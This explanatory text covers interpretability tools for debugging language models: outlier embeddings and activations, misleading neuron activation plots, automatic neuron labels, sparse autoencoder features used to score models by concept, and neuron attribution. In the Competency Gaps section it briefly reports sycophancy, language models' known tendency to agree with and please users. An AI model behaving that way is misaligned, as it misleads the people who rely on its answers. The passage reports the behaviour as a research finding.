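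Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it, and they largely don't preserve longer distances. They show small groups better, but the size of a group and the gap between two groups mean little. With some settings they can make random points look clustered.

These methods can also hide outliers. UMAP, which Li and colleagues used for their map, first links each point to its nearest neighbours, and the strength of each link is

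W = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

where d is the distance to the neighbour, ρ is the distance to the closest neighbour, and σ adjusts for how crowded the area is. The link to the closest neighbour always has strength 1, whether that neighbour is very near or extremely far away. A token a long way from all others can therefore end up right beside a group on the map. A histogram of distances or lengths would show it clearly.

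A cluster on the map can be checked against the full embeddings. In Li and colleagues' data, about 7% of the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B consists of glitch tokens. If they were scattered at random, a glitch token's 50 nearest neighbours would include about 3.6 other glitch tokens on average. If the actual average were 20, the tokens would be clustered, whatever the map looked like. Repeating the count with 10 and 200 neighbours makes the result less dependent on the choice of 50. GlitchHunter searches the full embeddings and uses the map only as an illustration.

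### Very large activations

Unlike glitch tokens, which stand out because the model has learned too little about them, some activations stand out because the model depends on them. These outliers are entries in the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Engineers found them when trying to make models smaller.

To save memory, software can scale these entries so that the largest in magnitude just fits between −127 and 127, then round them to whole numbers. If the largest entry is 3, each whole-number step represents about 0.02, and rounding loses little precision. If the largest is 60, each step represents about 0.47, and every entry below about 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero.

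*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) plotted large activations across models of different sizes. It counted a position in the activation vector as an outlier if its value reached at least 6 in a quarter of the layers and for 6% of the tokens. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, outliers appeared in every layer and for about three quarters of the tokens, but in only about six positions. Setting those positions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random positions changed it by about 0.1%.

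The fault was in the rounding. Ordinary rounding had raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08. Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier positions at higher precision and rounded the other 99.9%, which brought perplexity back to 12.45.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for even rarer values, above 100 and roughly a thousand times the typical size. In Llama 2 7B, they found them on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break, at two positions in the list. Setting four of these values to zero cut average accuracy on a group of standard tests from about 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual average left accuracy almost unchanged. The model depends on the values being large, but they hardly vary with the text, so they probably carry no information about it.

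An attention head's weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is useful, so heads often put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The massive activations seem to serve to mark the tokens that heads use as sinks.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a learned value between zero and one that depends on the current token. This gave heads another way to contribute nothing. In models trained this way from the start, the average share of attention on the first token fell from about 47% to 5%, and the massive activations shrank as well. The models also predicted text slightly better.

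## Neuron activation plots and how they mislead

Most neurons have no outlying values, so a developer who wants to know what one of them responds to has to look at the text that activates it. To make an activation plot, software runs a large collection of text (a corpus) through the model and records one neuron's activation on every token. It can then show the results in three ways:

- Coloured text, with a darker background on tokens where the activation is higher.
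- The strongest examples, usually the ten or twenty passages that contain the neuron's highest activations.
- A histogram of every activation in the corpus.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are the easiest to interpret. When the top ten all have something in common, a researcher may name the neuron after it without looking further.

### A neuron that seems to detect dates

Suppose the corpus has 10 million tokens and a neuron's activations run from 0 to 10. In each of the ten strongest examples, the neuron is active on the day in a date, such as the "14" in "March 14", so the developer labels the neuron "dates". The table summarizes the full set of activations.

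| Activation | Tokens | Average activation | Share in dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 9 | 95% |
| 4 to 8 | 1,800 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 1 to 4 | 18,000 | 2 | 10% |

Only 2,890 of these 20,000 tokens, or 14%, are in dates. Most of the others are numbers in phrases such as "Room 14", "Highway 61" and "Windows 11". A better label would be "a number after a capitalised name", and dates are the examples that activate the neuron most.

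The weaker activations matter because there are so many of them. If we multiply the number of tokens in each row by their average activation, the bottom row accounts for about 75% of the neuron's total activation over the corpus, and the top row for 4%. A developer trying to find out why the model confuses versions of Windows would have good reason to inspect this neuron, but would probably skip it because of its label.

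The histogram shows that nearly all the activations are far below those of the ten examples, but it doesn't show the text that produced them. Reading ten of the 20,000 tokens at random would help, although on average nine would come from the bottom row and the developer might see no dates at all. Reading ten from each row works better. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 of them at random. For this neuron, about six of the 15 would not be dates, which is enough to cast doubt on the label, though none of the 15 would come from the bottom row.

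### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in real neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The final layer of BERT, an older Google model, produces a list of 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence. The researchers treated each position in that list as a neuron, so each sentence gave one activation per neuron.

The study used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a broader sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described events on a particular date, and in the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. The model was the same each time, but each of these datasets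 alone would have suggested a different, clear label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers asked people whether each set of ten sentences contained a pattern, such as a shared topic or a similar length. Some sets were the strongest examples for a neuron. Others were the strongest examples for a random direction, a random weighted mixture of the 768 numbers, and the rest were sentences picked at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how the software had chosen the sentences.

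| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Within one dataset, the patterns were mostly real. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron itself means anything. The patterns also changed between datasets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one.

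Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a second test that did not depend on anyone's reading of ten sentences. They sorted each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. In any single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. If the trends in the four datasets were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.5%, so a few of the trends are probably general properties of the model.

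The paper gives three reasons for the illusion:

1. **The datasets are unlike each other.** A simple classifier could tell from BERT's numbers which dataset a sentence came from. The highest activations in each dataset therefore come from different kinds of sentence.
2. **Similar sentences have similar numbers.** They form small groups, and the strongest examples in any direction often come from the same group. Ten neighbours will have something in common whatever the direction represents. Sets in which people saw a pattern did resemble groups of neighbours more closely than sets in which they saw none.
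3. **People differ in how readily they see patterns.** One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

The illusion persisted without the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest, and also without the furthest 10%, so a handful of odd sentences probably didn't cause it. They were a plausible cause because that 1% supplied 48% of all the strongest examples in the Quora data.

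The 80% and 2.5 figures may not apply to the neurons inside a chatbot's layers, which differ from BERT's sentence-level numbers. The first two causes seem likely to apply, because any corpus covers only part of what people write and today's models also give similar texts similar numbers.

Before naming a neuron, a developer should read examples from the whole range of its activations and from several datasets, including one that resembles the prompts that produce the error. If a model makes mistakes in medical advice, a label based on Wikipedia may describe something the neuron never does in a medical conversation. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, makes the related point that studies asking members of the public to judge labels typically show only the highest activations and produce unreliable results.

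### Neurons with several meanings

The dates neuron has one meaning that is broader than its label. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to quantities and periods of time, to personal experiences or opinions, and to words such as "a" before certain nouns. A common explanation is that the training text involves more concepts than the model has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

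A plot that shows only a neuron's strongest examples can easily hide its other meanings. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on dates but never exceeds 6 on insults. Its ten strongest examples may all be dates, even if it is active on insults more often. A developer who discovers that the neuron responds to insults and switches it off to make the model more polite may also make the model worse at dates. These mixed meanings are one reason many researchers now study sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

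### Descriptions written by a language model

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a human expert took about 3.6 minutes to describe a neuron. At that speed, describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 27,500 hours. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to automate the work and applied it to every neuron in GPT-2:

1. One language model, the explainer, reads the neuron's strongest examples with the activations marked and writes a description.
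2. Another model, the simulator, sees the description and some text, but not the neuron's activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences that fitted each description and searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active. The neurons were active on only 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text on which the neurons were active. For example, one neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

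The scores were high because the scoring used only ten passages per neuron, five from among those that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages contains it, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

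In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce used an improved version of the method to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took their examples from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. Llama's neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each has two descriptions. For example, one neuron has strongly positive activations on mentions of eastern places, such as "the east coast", and strongly negative activations on mentions of the Pacific Northwest.

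The main improvement was to write 25 descriptions each time and keep the one with the highest score. In an illustration with five descriptions of one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01. The best description scored 0.86 and listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB". The whole database cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

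On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. This comparison favours the software a little, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer. With a simulator that had no such training, the software scored 0.38 and the expert 0.34. The expert had access to the trained simulator and could revise each description to raise its score. The software appears to write descriptions about as well as a careful person who looks at the same examples.

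The scoring again used mostly the strongest examples, with 20 of the strongest passages and five random ones. The invented dates neuron would do well on this test because the 20 strongest passages would probably all contain dates, and five random passages of 65 tokens would have only about a 43% chance of including any of the other numbers it responds to. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions do not represent a neuron's full behaviour. They also found neurons with labels about the Bible that were active on unrelated text. Transluce wrote the descriptions for Monitor, its interface for debugging models, so a developer may well come across neurons like these while looking for the cause of an error.

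### NeuronScope's separate descriptions

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles polysemantic neurons by writing several descriptions for each. A language model first drafts broad explanations from the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. A second step splits these into single conditions, and a third groups similar conditions by their embeddings. The software then rewrites one description from each group up to five times and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

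They tried the rewriting on four layers in each of three models, and it raised the average score in every layer, by about 0.05 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In layer 5 of Llama, the score rose from 0.453 to 0.508. However, the baseline is the same system without the rewriting, and the rewriting selects for the same kind of score that the paper reports. The paper compares its descriptions with those from Transluce's method only by showing a few pairs side by side.

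NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other two models. These are probably not typical neurons, because Liu and colleagues studied the 200 that were active most often in each layer. The descriptions also do not always correspond to separate meanings. For one neuron in layer 5, the baseline description was of certain US city names, such as Corvallis and Fort Collins, often next to a mention of a university. NeuronScope's three descriptions were the token "Rolla" (one of those cities), towns with notable institutions, and any town in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so they look more like guesses at a single meaning than separate meanings.

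### ROTATE and the neuron's weights

Any method that starts from examples depends on which examples the corpus contains. ROTATE, described in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), looks for a neuron's meanings in its weights instead. It multiplies the neuron's list of weights, w, by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. If the neuron has a single clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme scores while the rest stay near the average. A statistic called kurtosis measures how strongly the scores follow this pattern.

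A polysemantic neuron mixes several such lists, so its kurtosis tends to be low. ROTATE searches for a new list of weights, v, that has high kurtosis but still resembles w. It does so by minimising

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where cos(w, v) is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The software then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. Each v that it finds is a "channel". (It also has to hide known glitch tokens, because their unusual embeddings would otherwise attract the search.) Finally, a language model names each channel from its top tokens and from some text that activates it, so the labels still depend partly on a corpus.

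To test the labels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 texts that matched each label and 40 that did not. The neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts for 46% to 71% of ROTATE's labels, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% of labels from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% of random labels. ROTATE did clearly better than the alternatives, but in three of the four layers tested, about half of its labels failed or nearly failed the test.

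The ROTATE paper combined each neuron's channels into one description and compared it with Transluce's description on 150 Llama neurons. A language model read a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, it chose ROTATE's description 63% to 69% of the time. ROTATE's lead was smaller on the texts with the strongest activations, where Transluce's method gets its examples. This fits the idea that descriptions based on the strongest examples cover weaker activations poorly.

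However, the judge saw only texts that activated the neuron, so the test does not penalise a description for matching too much. A description that combines dozens of channels has more chances to match any given text. Adding texts that did not activate the neuron would show whether ROTATE's descriptions are more accurate or just broader. Most of the activation range also remains untested, because even the text ranked 500th is close to the top of a large corpus.

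### What a Neuronpedia page shows

Neuronpedia is an open-source website for looking up neurons, features and other internal units of open models. As of October 2026, it covers models such as Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Users can search the descriptions of more than 50 million units, or enter a passage and see which units it activates most.

Each unit has its own page. The page usually includes:

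- an automatic description and the name of the model that wrote it
- the strongest examples, as coloured text
- the tokens whose scores the unit raises and lowers most
- the density, which is the share of tokens on which the unit is active
- a box where the user can enter new text and see the activations

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, users can vote on descriptions, add their own and leave comments. A language model has scored some descriptions out of 100.

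On Neuronpedia, one feature in layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "phrases related to automation and automatic processes", which GPT-4o mini wrote. Neuronpedia lists the feature as active on 0.046% of tokens in 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 1,450 of 3.1 million tokens. The output tokens it promotes most include "/manual" and "/auto", which fit the label, and "620" and "arb", which don't obviously fit.

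Label quality varies a lot. One of Neuronpedia's current labelling methods gives a language model 24 tokens around each of the unit's highest activations, along with the ten tokens the unit raises most. A 2025 list of labels from this method includes sensible ones, such as "browser developer tools", but also "M", for a unit whose example is about monogamy, and a label made up of several hundred words of the labelling model's unfinished reasoning. The box for entering new text is therefore probably the most useful part of the page for debugging. A developer can enter ten prompts that produce the error and ten similar prompts that do not, and see whether the unit responds as its label suggests.

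### What a correct label leaves open

Even if a label passes all these tests and the neuron is active only on dates, an activation plot does not show the developer whether the neuron affects the model's wrong answers about dates.

Huang and colleagues tested this directly for the GPT-4 labels. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which it completes correctly. They then replaced the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with the value it had on a prompt with a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels, even though these were among the highest-scoring labels. This may be partly because a model spreads a concept such as the year over many neurons, so changing one would have little effect even if its label were right.

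## Scoring a model by the concepts active inside it

A developer can split a test set only by properties that somebody has labelled or that software can extract from the text. Activity inside the model could supply thousands more labels, but individual neurons make poor labels because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to produce units with one meaning each, and researchers have used these units to break down a model's test results by concept.

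### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a second network that developers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its input is x, the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. The SAE computes an activation for each of its features and then tries to rebuild the list from them:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Here a is the list of feature activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and training sets the W and b terms. The function σ turns most of the activations into zeros. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the constant b_dec. Training minimises

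loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (penalty for active features)

where α sets how strongly the penalty counts against an accurate copy. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues mostly use one that keeps the 64 largest of 16,384 activations for each token.

An SAE usually has many more features than x has entries. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,536 features for the 4,096 entries of x, so meanings that have to share a neuron can each get their own feature. For example, a feature for dates and another for numbers might be active on the "14" in "March 14", while nearly all the rest are zero.

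The features come without names, so a language model usually labels each one from the examples that activate it most strongly. Those examples can be misleading, just as they are for neurons. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer method, which shows the labelling model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not.

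### The Competency Gaps method

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use SAE features, which they call concepts, to score models. They published the method in December 2025 and revised the paper in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. Software runs each test question through the model and the SAE. For each concept, it adds up the activations on all the question's tokens and divides by the number of tokens. The result, s, measures how strongly the question activates the concept.
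2. The benchmark's own scoring rule gives the model's answer a mark, m, from 0 to 1.
3. The concept's score on that benchmark is the average mark, weighted by s:

   score = Σ(m × s) / Σ s

4. The software averages the scores from all benchmarks in which the concept is active, giving each benchmark equal weight.
5. A concept is a "model gap" if this average is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

Suppose three questions activate a concept at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. The score is (0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1) / 1 = 0.2. Plain accuracy on the same questions is 0.67. The score is much lower because the model missed the question most closely related to the concept.

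A companion measure shows how well a benchmark covers a concept:

coverage = (sum of s for the concept) / (average of that sum over all concepts)

A concept has a coverage of 3 if its activations add up to 15 and the average concept's add up to 5. Bohacek and colleagues average coverage across benchmarks and call a concept missing if the result is below the same threshold of 0.007. Of the remaining concepts, they call the lowest tenth underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented.

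### Gaps in the benchmarks

The study covers five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The ten main benchmarks test factual accuracy, maths, reasoning and social bias. With Llama's SAE, 314 concepts (about 1%) were missing from all ten, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Every benchmark except one missed at least 30% of the concepts. This is unsurprising because many concepts are irrelevant to what a given benchmark tests, as football is to maths.

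Some of the concepts may be missing because of how the method reads the data. On the ten main benchmarks, it measures activations only on the questions. A concept that describes something an assistant does, such as asking for more information, is more likely to be active on the answers, so it could be missing even if the model often does it. When Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to conversations from Chatbot Arena, they included the answers for this reason.

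Coverage scores are more convincing when someone checks them against the benchmark's questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen's concepts for Cuba and for invasions or military conflict were rarely active together. This suggested that the exam had no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Bohacek and colleagues report that a keyword search and a manual review found none. Concepts for compilation and computer security also had low coverage on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, and none of its twelve source projects is a compiler or a security project. A developer can confirm such gaps in a few minutes, then fill them by writing new questions.

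### Gaps in the models

Llama did best on concepts related to programming and helpfulness, such as "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Its weakest concepts included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Bohacek and colleagues connect this contrast with sycophancy, models' known tendency to agree with users and please them. Other weak concepts, including dates and durations, palindromes and addition, also matched problems that earlier researchers had described.

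The paper presents one group of weaknesses, appeals to intuition, as new. The group includes concepts such as "Intuitive understanding and natural ease of use". The published support for it is two existing test questions, from different benchmarks, that Llama answered incorrectly.

The sycophancy finding depends on treating a concept's label as the skill being tested. None of the ten benchmarks mainly tests whether a model refuses requests. A low score for "politely reject" means Llama did badly on questions whose text activated that feature. Those questions may concern offensive stereotypes, for instance, and the model's error may have nothing to do with refusing. To measure refusals, a developer would have to send the model requests it should refuse and count how often it complied.

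### Comparing the gaps with other methods

In the appendices, Bohacek and colleagues compare the gaps they found with those from two automated testing tools: garak, which probes for security and safety problems, and AutoDetect, which has language models write and mark questions in 116 categories of maths, coding and instruction following. A language model matched each tool's categories to SAE concepts.

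| Model | Tool | Categories compared | Flagged by the tool | Of those, also flagged by Competency Gaps | All flagged by Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | garak | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoDetect | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| Gemma 2 2B | garak | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AutoDetect | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

The paper emphasises that the method recovered 98% to 100% of the gaps the other tools had found. But it flagged 115 of AutoDetect's 116 categories as weak for one model and all 116 for the other, so a program that called every category weak would do as well on them.

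This is almost inevitable because a category seems to count as a gap if any concept matched to it is a gap, and the paper reports over 10,000 gaps among Gemma's 16,104 labelled concepts. Five of Gemma's concepts picked at random would have an over 99% chance of including at least one gap.

The number of gaps is hard to explain. By the paper's definition, a concept is a gap only if the model's weighted accuracy on it is below 0.7%. Gemma solved only 5.3% of the MATH problems, but its accuracy is unlikely to be that low on well over half of its concepts. Either most of these concepts are active on very few questions, or the appendices use a looser definition than the main text.

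Bohacek and colleagues also ran EvalTree, which sorts test questions into a tree of skills, on MATH. For the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, EvalTree flagged Vieta's formulas (rules that relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients) and systems of linear equations. Competency Gaps flagged "multi-digit numbers", "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context" and "code blocks in C# with curly braces". EvalTree's descriptions are easier to act on, because a developer can write new questions about Vieta's formulas. "Boxed numerical answers" could mean the model is bad at arithmetic, as Bohacek and colleagues suggest, or that the scoring script misreads boxed answers.

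### How a concept can score near zero by chance

Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and a concept is equally active on three of them. The model has a 12.5% chance of getting all three wrong, which would give the concept a score of zero. If 5,000 concepts are each active on three questions, about 625 of them will score zero by chance and be counted as gaps.

The weighting makes the problem worse, because a few strong activations can outweigh all the others. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted questions that would provide the same amount of evidence:

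effective number = (Σ s)² / Σ s²

In the example with activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the three questions count as only about 1.5 questions. If one question supplied 80% of a concept's activation and 49 others shared the rest equally, the 50 would count as about 1.6.

When listing the best and worst concepts for Qwen, Mistral and the DeepSeek-trained model, Bohacek and colleagues kept only concepts active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions. They mention no such filter for Llama, whose results include the refusal and intuition concepts. Llama's highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and least-covered concepts all include some about the assistant's own conduct. Chance would also produce this pattern, because concepts with little data, like small slices, often have extreme scores.

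The paper's stability test does not settle this. Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random 20% of the questions each time, and the scores for Llama had a standard deviation of 0.014. Because each repeat shares most of its questions with the full set, this procedure captures only about half of the true sampling error, which would be nearer 0.028 and still small for a typical concept. However, if a concept is active on just two questions and the model answers both wrongly, the concept scores zero in every repeat that includes either question, so its score looks perfectly stable.

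As with slices, a low score may only mean that the questions that activate the concept are hard. If only MATH problems activate a concept, Gemma's score for it will probably be near 5%. Comparing each question with others from the same benchmark would remove much of this effect, but the score would still show only a correlation between the concept and Gemma's accuracy.

### The one test with a new prompt

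Qwen had a low score for the concept "Foreign languages, names", so Bohacek and colleagues tested this gap with a new logic puzzle about two people. They ran the puzzle ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names "Omar" and "Mahmoud". Qwen solved it eight times without the names and three times with them.

The idea is sound, because the two versions differ only in the names, but the evidence is weak. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. All 20 runs used the same puzzle, so they provide little evidence about other puzzles. No version used names such as "Tom" and "James", so the drop could come from adding names of any kind. A stronger test might use 50 puzzles, each in three versions: without names, with common English names, and with Arabic names.

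The paper reports no fresh questions for the intuition concepts, so the weakness it presents as new remains a hypothesis.

### Whether the features would appear again

A slice based on an SAE feature is only as dependable as the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the concepts it uses.

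Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had one that pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average, since many appeared in almost every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% and the 30% are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and numbers of features.

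The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their labels were also more likely to describe spelling, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But as a group, the unstable features from each run covered much the same region of the activation space as those from other runs, so they were not pure noise. Each SAE divided that region differently.

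In Competency Gaps, rare concepts are therefore the most doubtful, because they are less likely to reappear and are active on fewer questions. Bohacek and colleagues partly checked how much the results depend on the SAE by analysing Llama's results with Gemma's activations and SAE. The spread of scores was similar, and some weak concepts matched, such as "Explaining time requirements and duration" and "Dates and numeric sequences". A few matching pairs from two lists of thousands are weak evidence that most gaps would carry over. A better check would count how many of Llama's gaps reappear with a second SAE trained on Llama.

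Features can also miss examples that belong in a slice. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists known problems with larger SAEs, including feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for cities might be inactive on "Paris" because Paris has its own feature. The score for cities would then leave out questions about Paris.

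If the SAE has no feature for a weakness, that weakness will not appear in the results. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. A developer using that SAE to look for weaknesses on dangerous topics could therefore miss them.

### Comparing texts by their features

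Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem of scoring by using SAEs to compare collections of text. One "reader" model processes every text, whichever model or person wrote it. They record which features are active in each text, then subtract each feature's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other. Because feature labels are often poor, they have a language model relabel the 200 features with the largest differences and turn them into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then checks every response for each hypothesised property.

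Jiang and colleagues compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images and text, with Vicuna-7B, the language model it was built from. On 1,000 chat prompts, LLaVA-Next inserted meaningless fragments with words such as "everybody" or "nobody" 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna-7B. In one case, it refused a sexual request normally and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker". This appears to be a real systematic error, although the count depends on the judge. They report that methods using only language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

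In a second case, they looked for odd pairings in the training data of Tulu 3, an open model finetuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often a feature i in the prompt occurred together with a feature j in the answer, compared with what chance would produce:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

where p is the share of examples that contain the feature or the pair. The result is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. To exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the software keeps only pairs whose labels have different meanings.

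In 10,000 training examples, features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt correlated with a feature for hope in the answer, because many answers to maths problems contained "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers one by one. Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes used it on coding questions of the same form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta finetuned from the same base model, never used it.

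This is better evidence of a model gap than anything Competency Gaps offers, because the new prompts confirm both the habit and the conditions that trigger it. The training data very probably caused the habit, though Jiang and colleagues don't report retraining the model to confirm this. The phrase "I hope it is correct" came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the data, and it is unclear whether Tulu 3's developers wanted their model to learn it. A language model that read the same data missed the pattern. Jiang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a simple count of repeated phrases, which would probably have found the phrase too, though not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

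## Testing whether a highlighted neuron causes the error

When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers 9.11. Many neurons are active when it makes this error, and some have labels such as the attacks of 11 September. These neurons may confuse the model, but the only way to find out is to change them and ask again. Two projects have tested the causes of this error by changing the model's internal activity, and they corrected it in quite different ways.

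### How Monitor chooses which neurons to show

*Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the debugging interface of the same name, which Transluce released that October. The user enters a prompt, and the software ranks Llama's neurons in one of two ways.

The simpler ranking uses normalised activation, which compares a neuron's activation with its usual values. The comparison is necessary because an activation of 2 may be extreme for one neuron and ordinary for another. But a neuron can rank highly and still have no effect on the answer.

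The other ranking uses attribution, which estimates each neuron's effect on one output token:

attribution = a × ∂(log p) / ∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the token. The second factor, called the gradient, is the rate at which log p rises with a. If a is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the attribution is 0.6. Setting the neuron to zero should then lower log p by about 0.6, which would cut a probability of 60% to about 33%. Switching off every neuron in turn would take 458,752 runs of the model, but software can compute all the gradients in a single backward pass.

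Attribution only estimates the effect of switching a neuron off, because the gradient describes small changes and switching a neuron off may be a large one. It is also misleading when the model is nearly certain. If only two tokens are plausible, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their scores. At p = 0.999, each neuron's attribution is therefore a thousandth of its estimated effect on that difference, so neurons that together decide the answer can all look unimportant.

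Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, avoid this problem by explaining the score of the wrong token minus the score of the right one. Their method still needs a single wrong token to explain, such as the "11" that the model writes after "9." instead of "8" in the 9.11 error. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen models on four standard benchmarks and kept only those in which the model clearly preferred the wrong token and replacing it put the solution back on track. Only about 21% qualified, ranging from 17% on long agent tasks to 41% on maths problems. They conclude that attribution is informative for some failures but does not apply to all of them.

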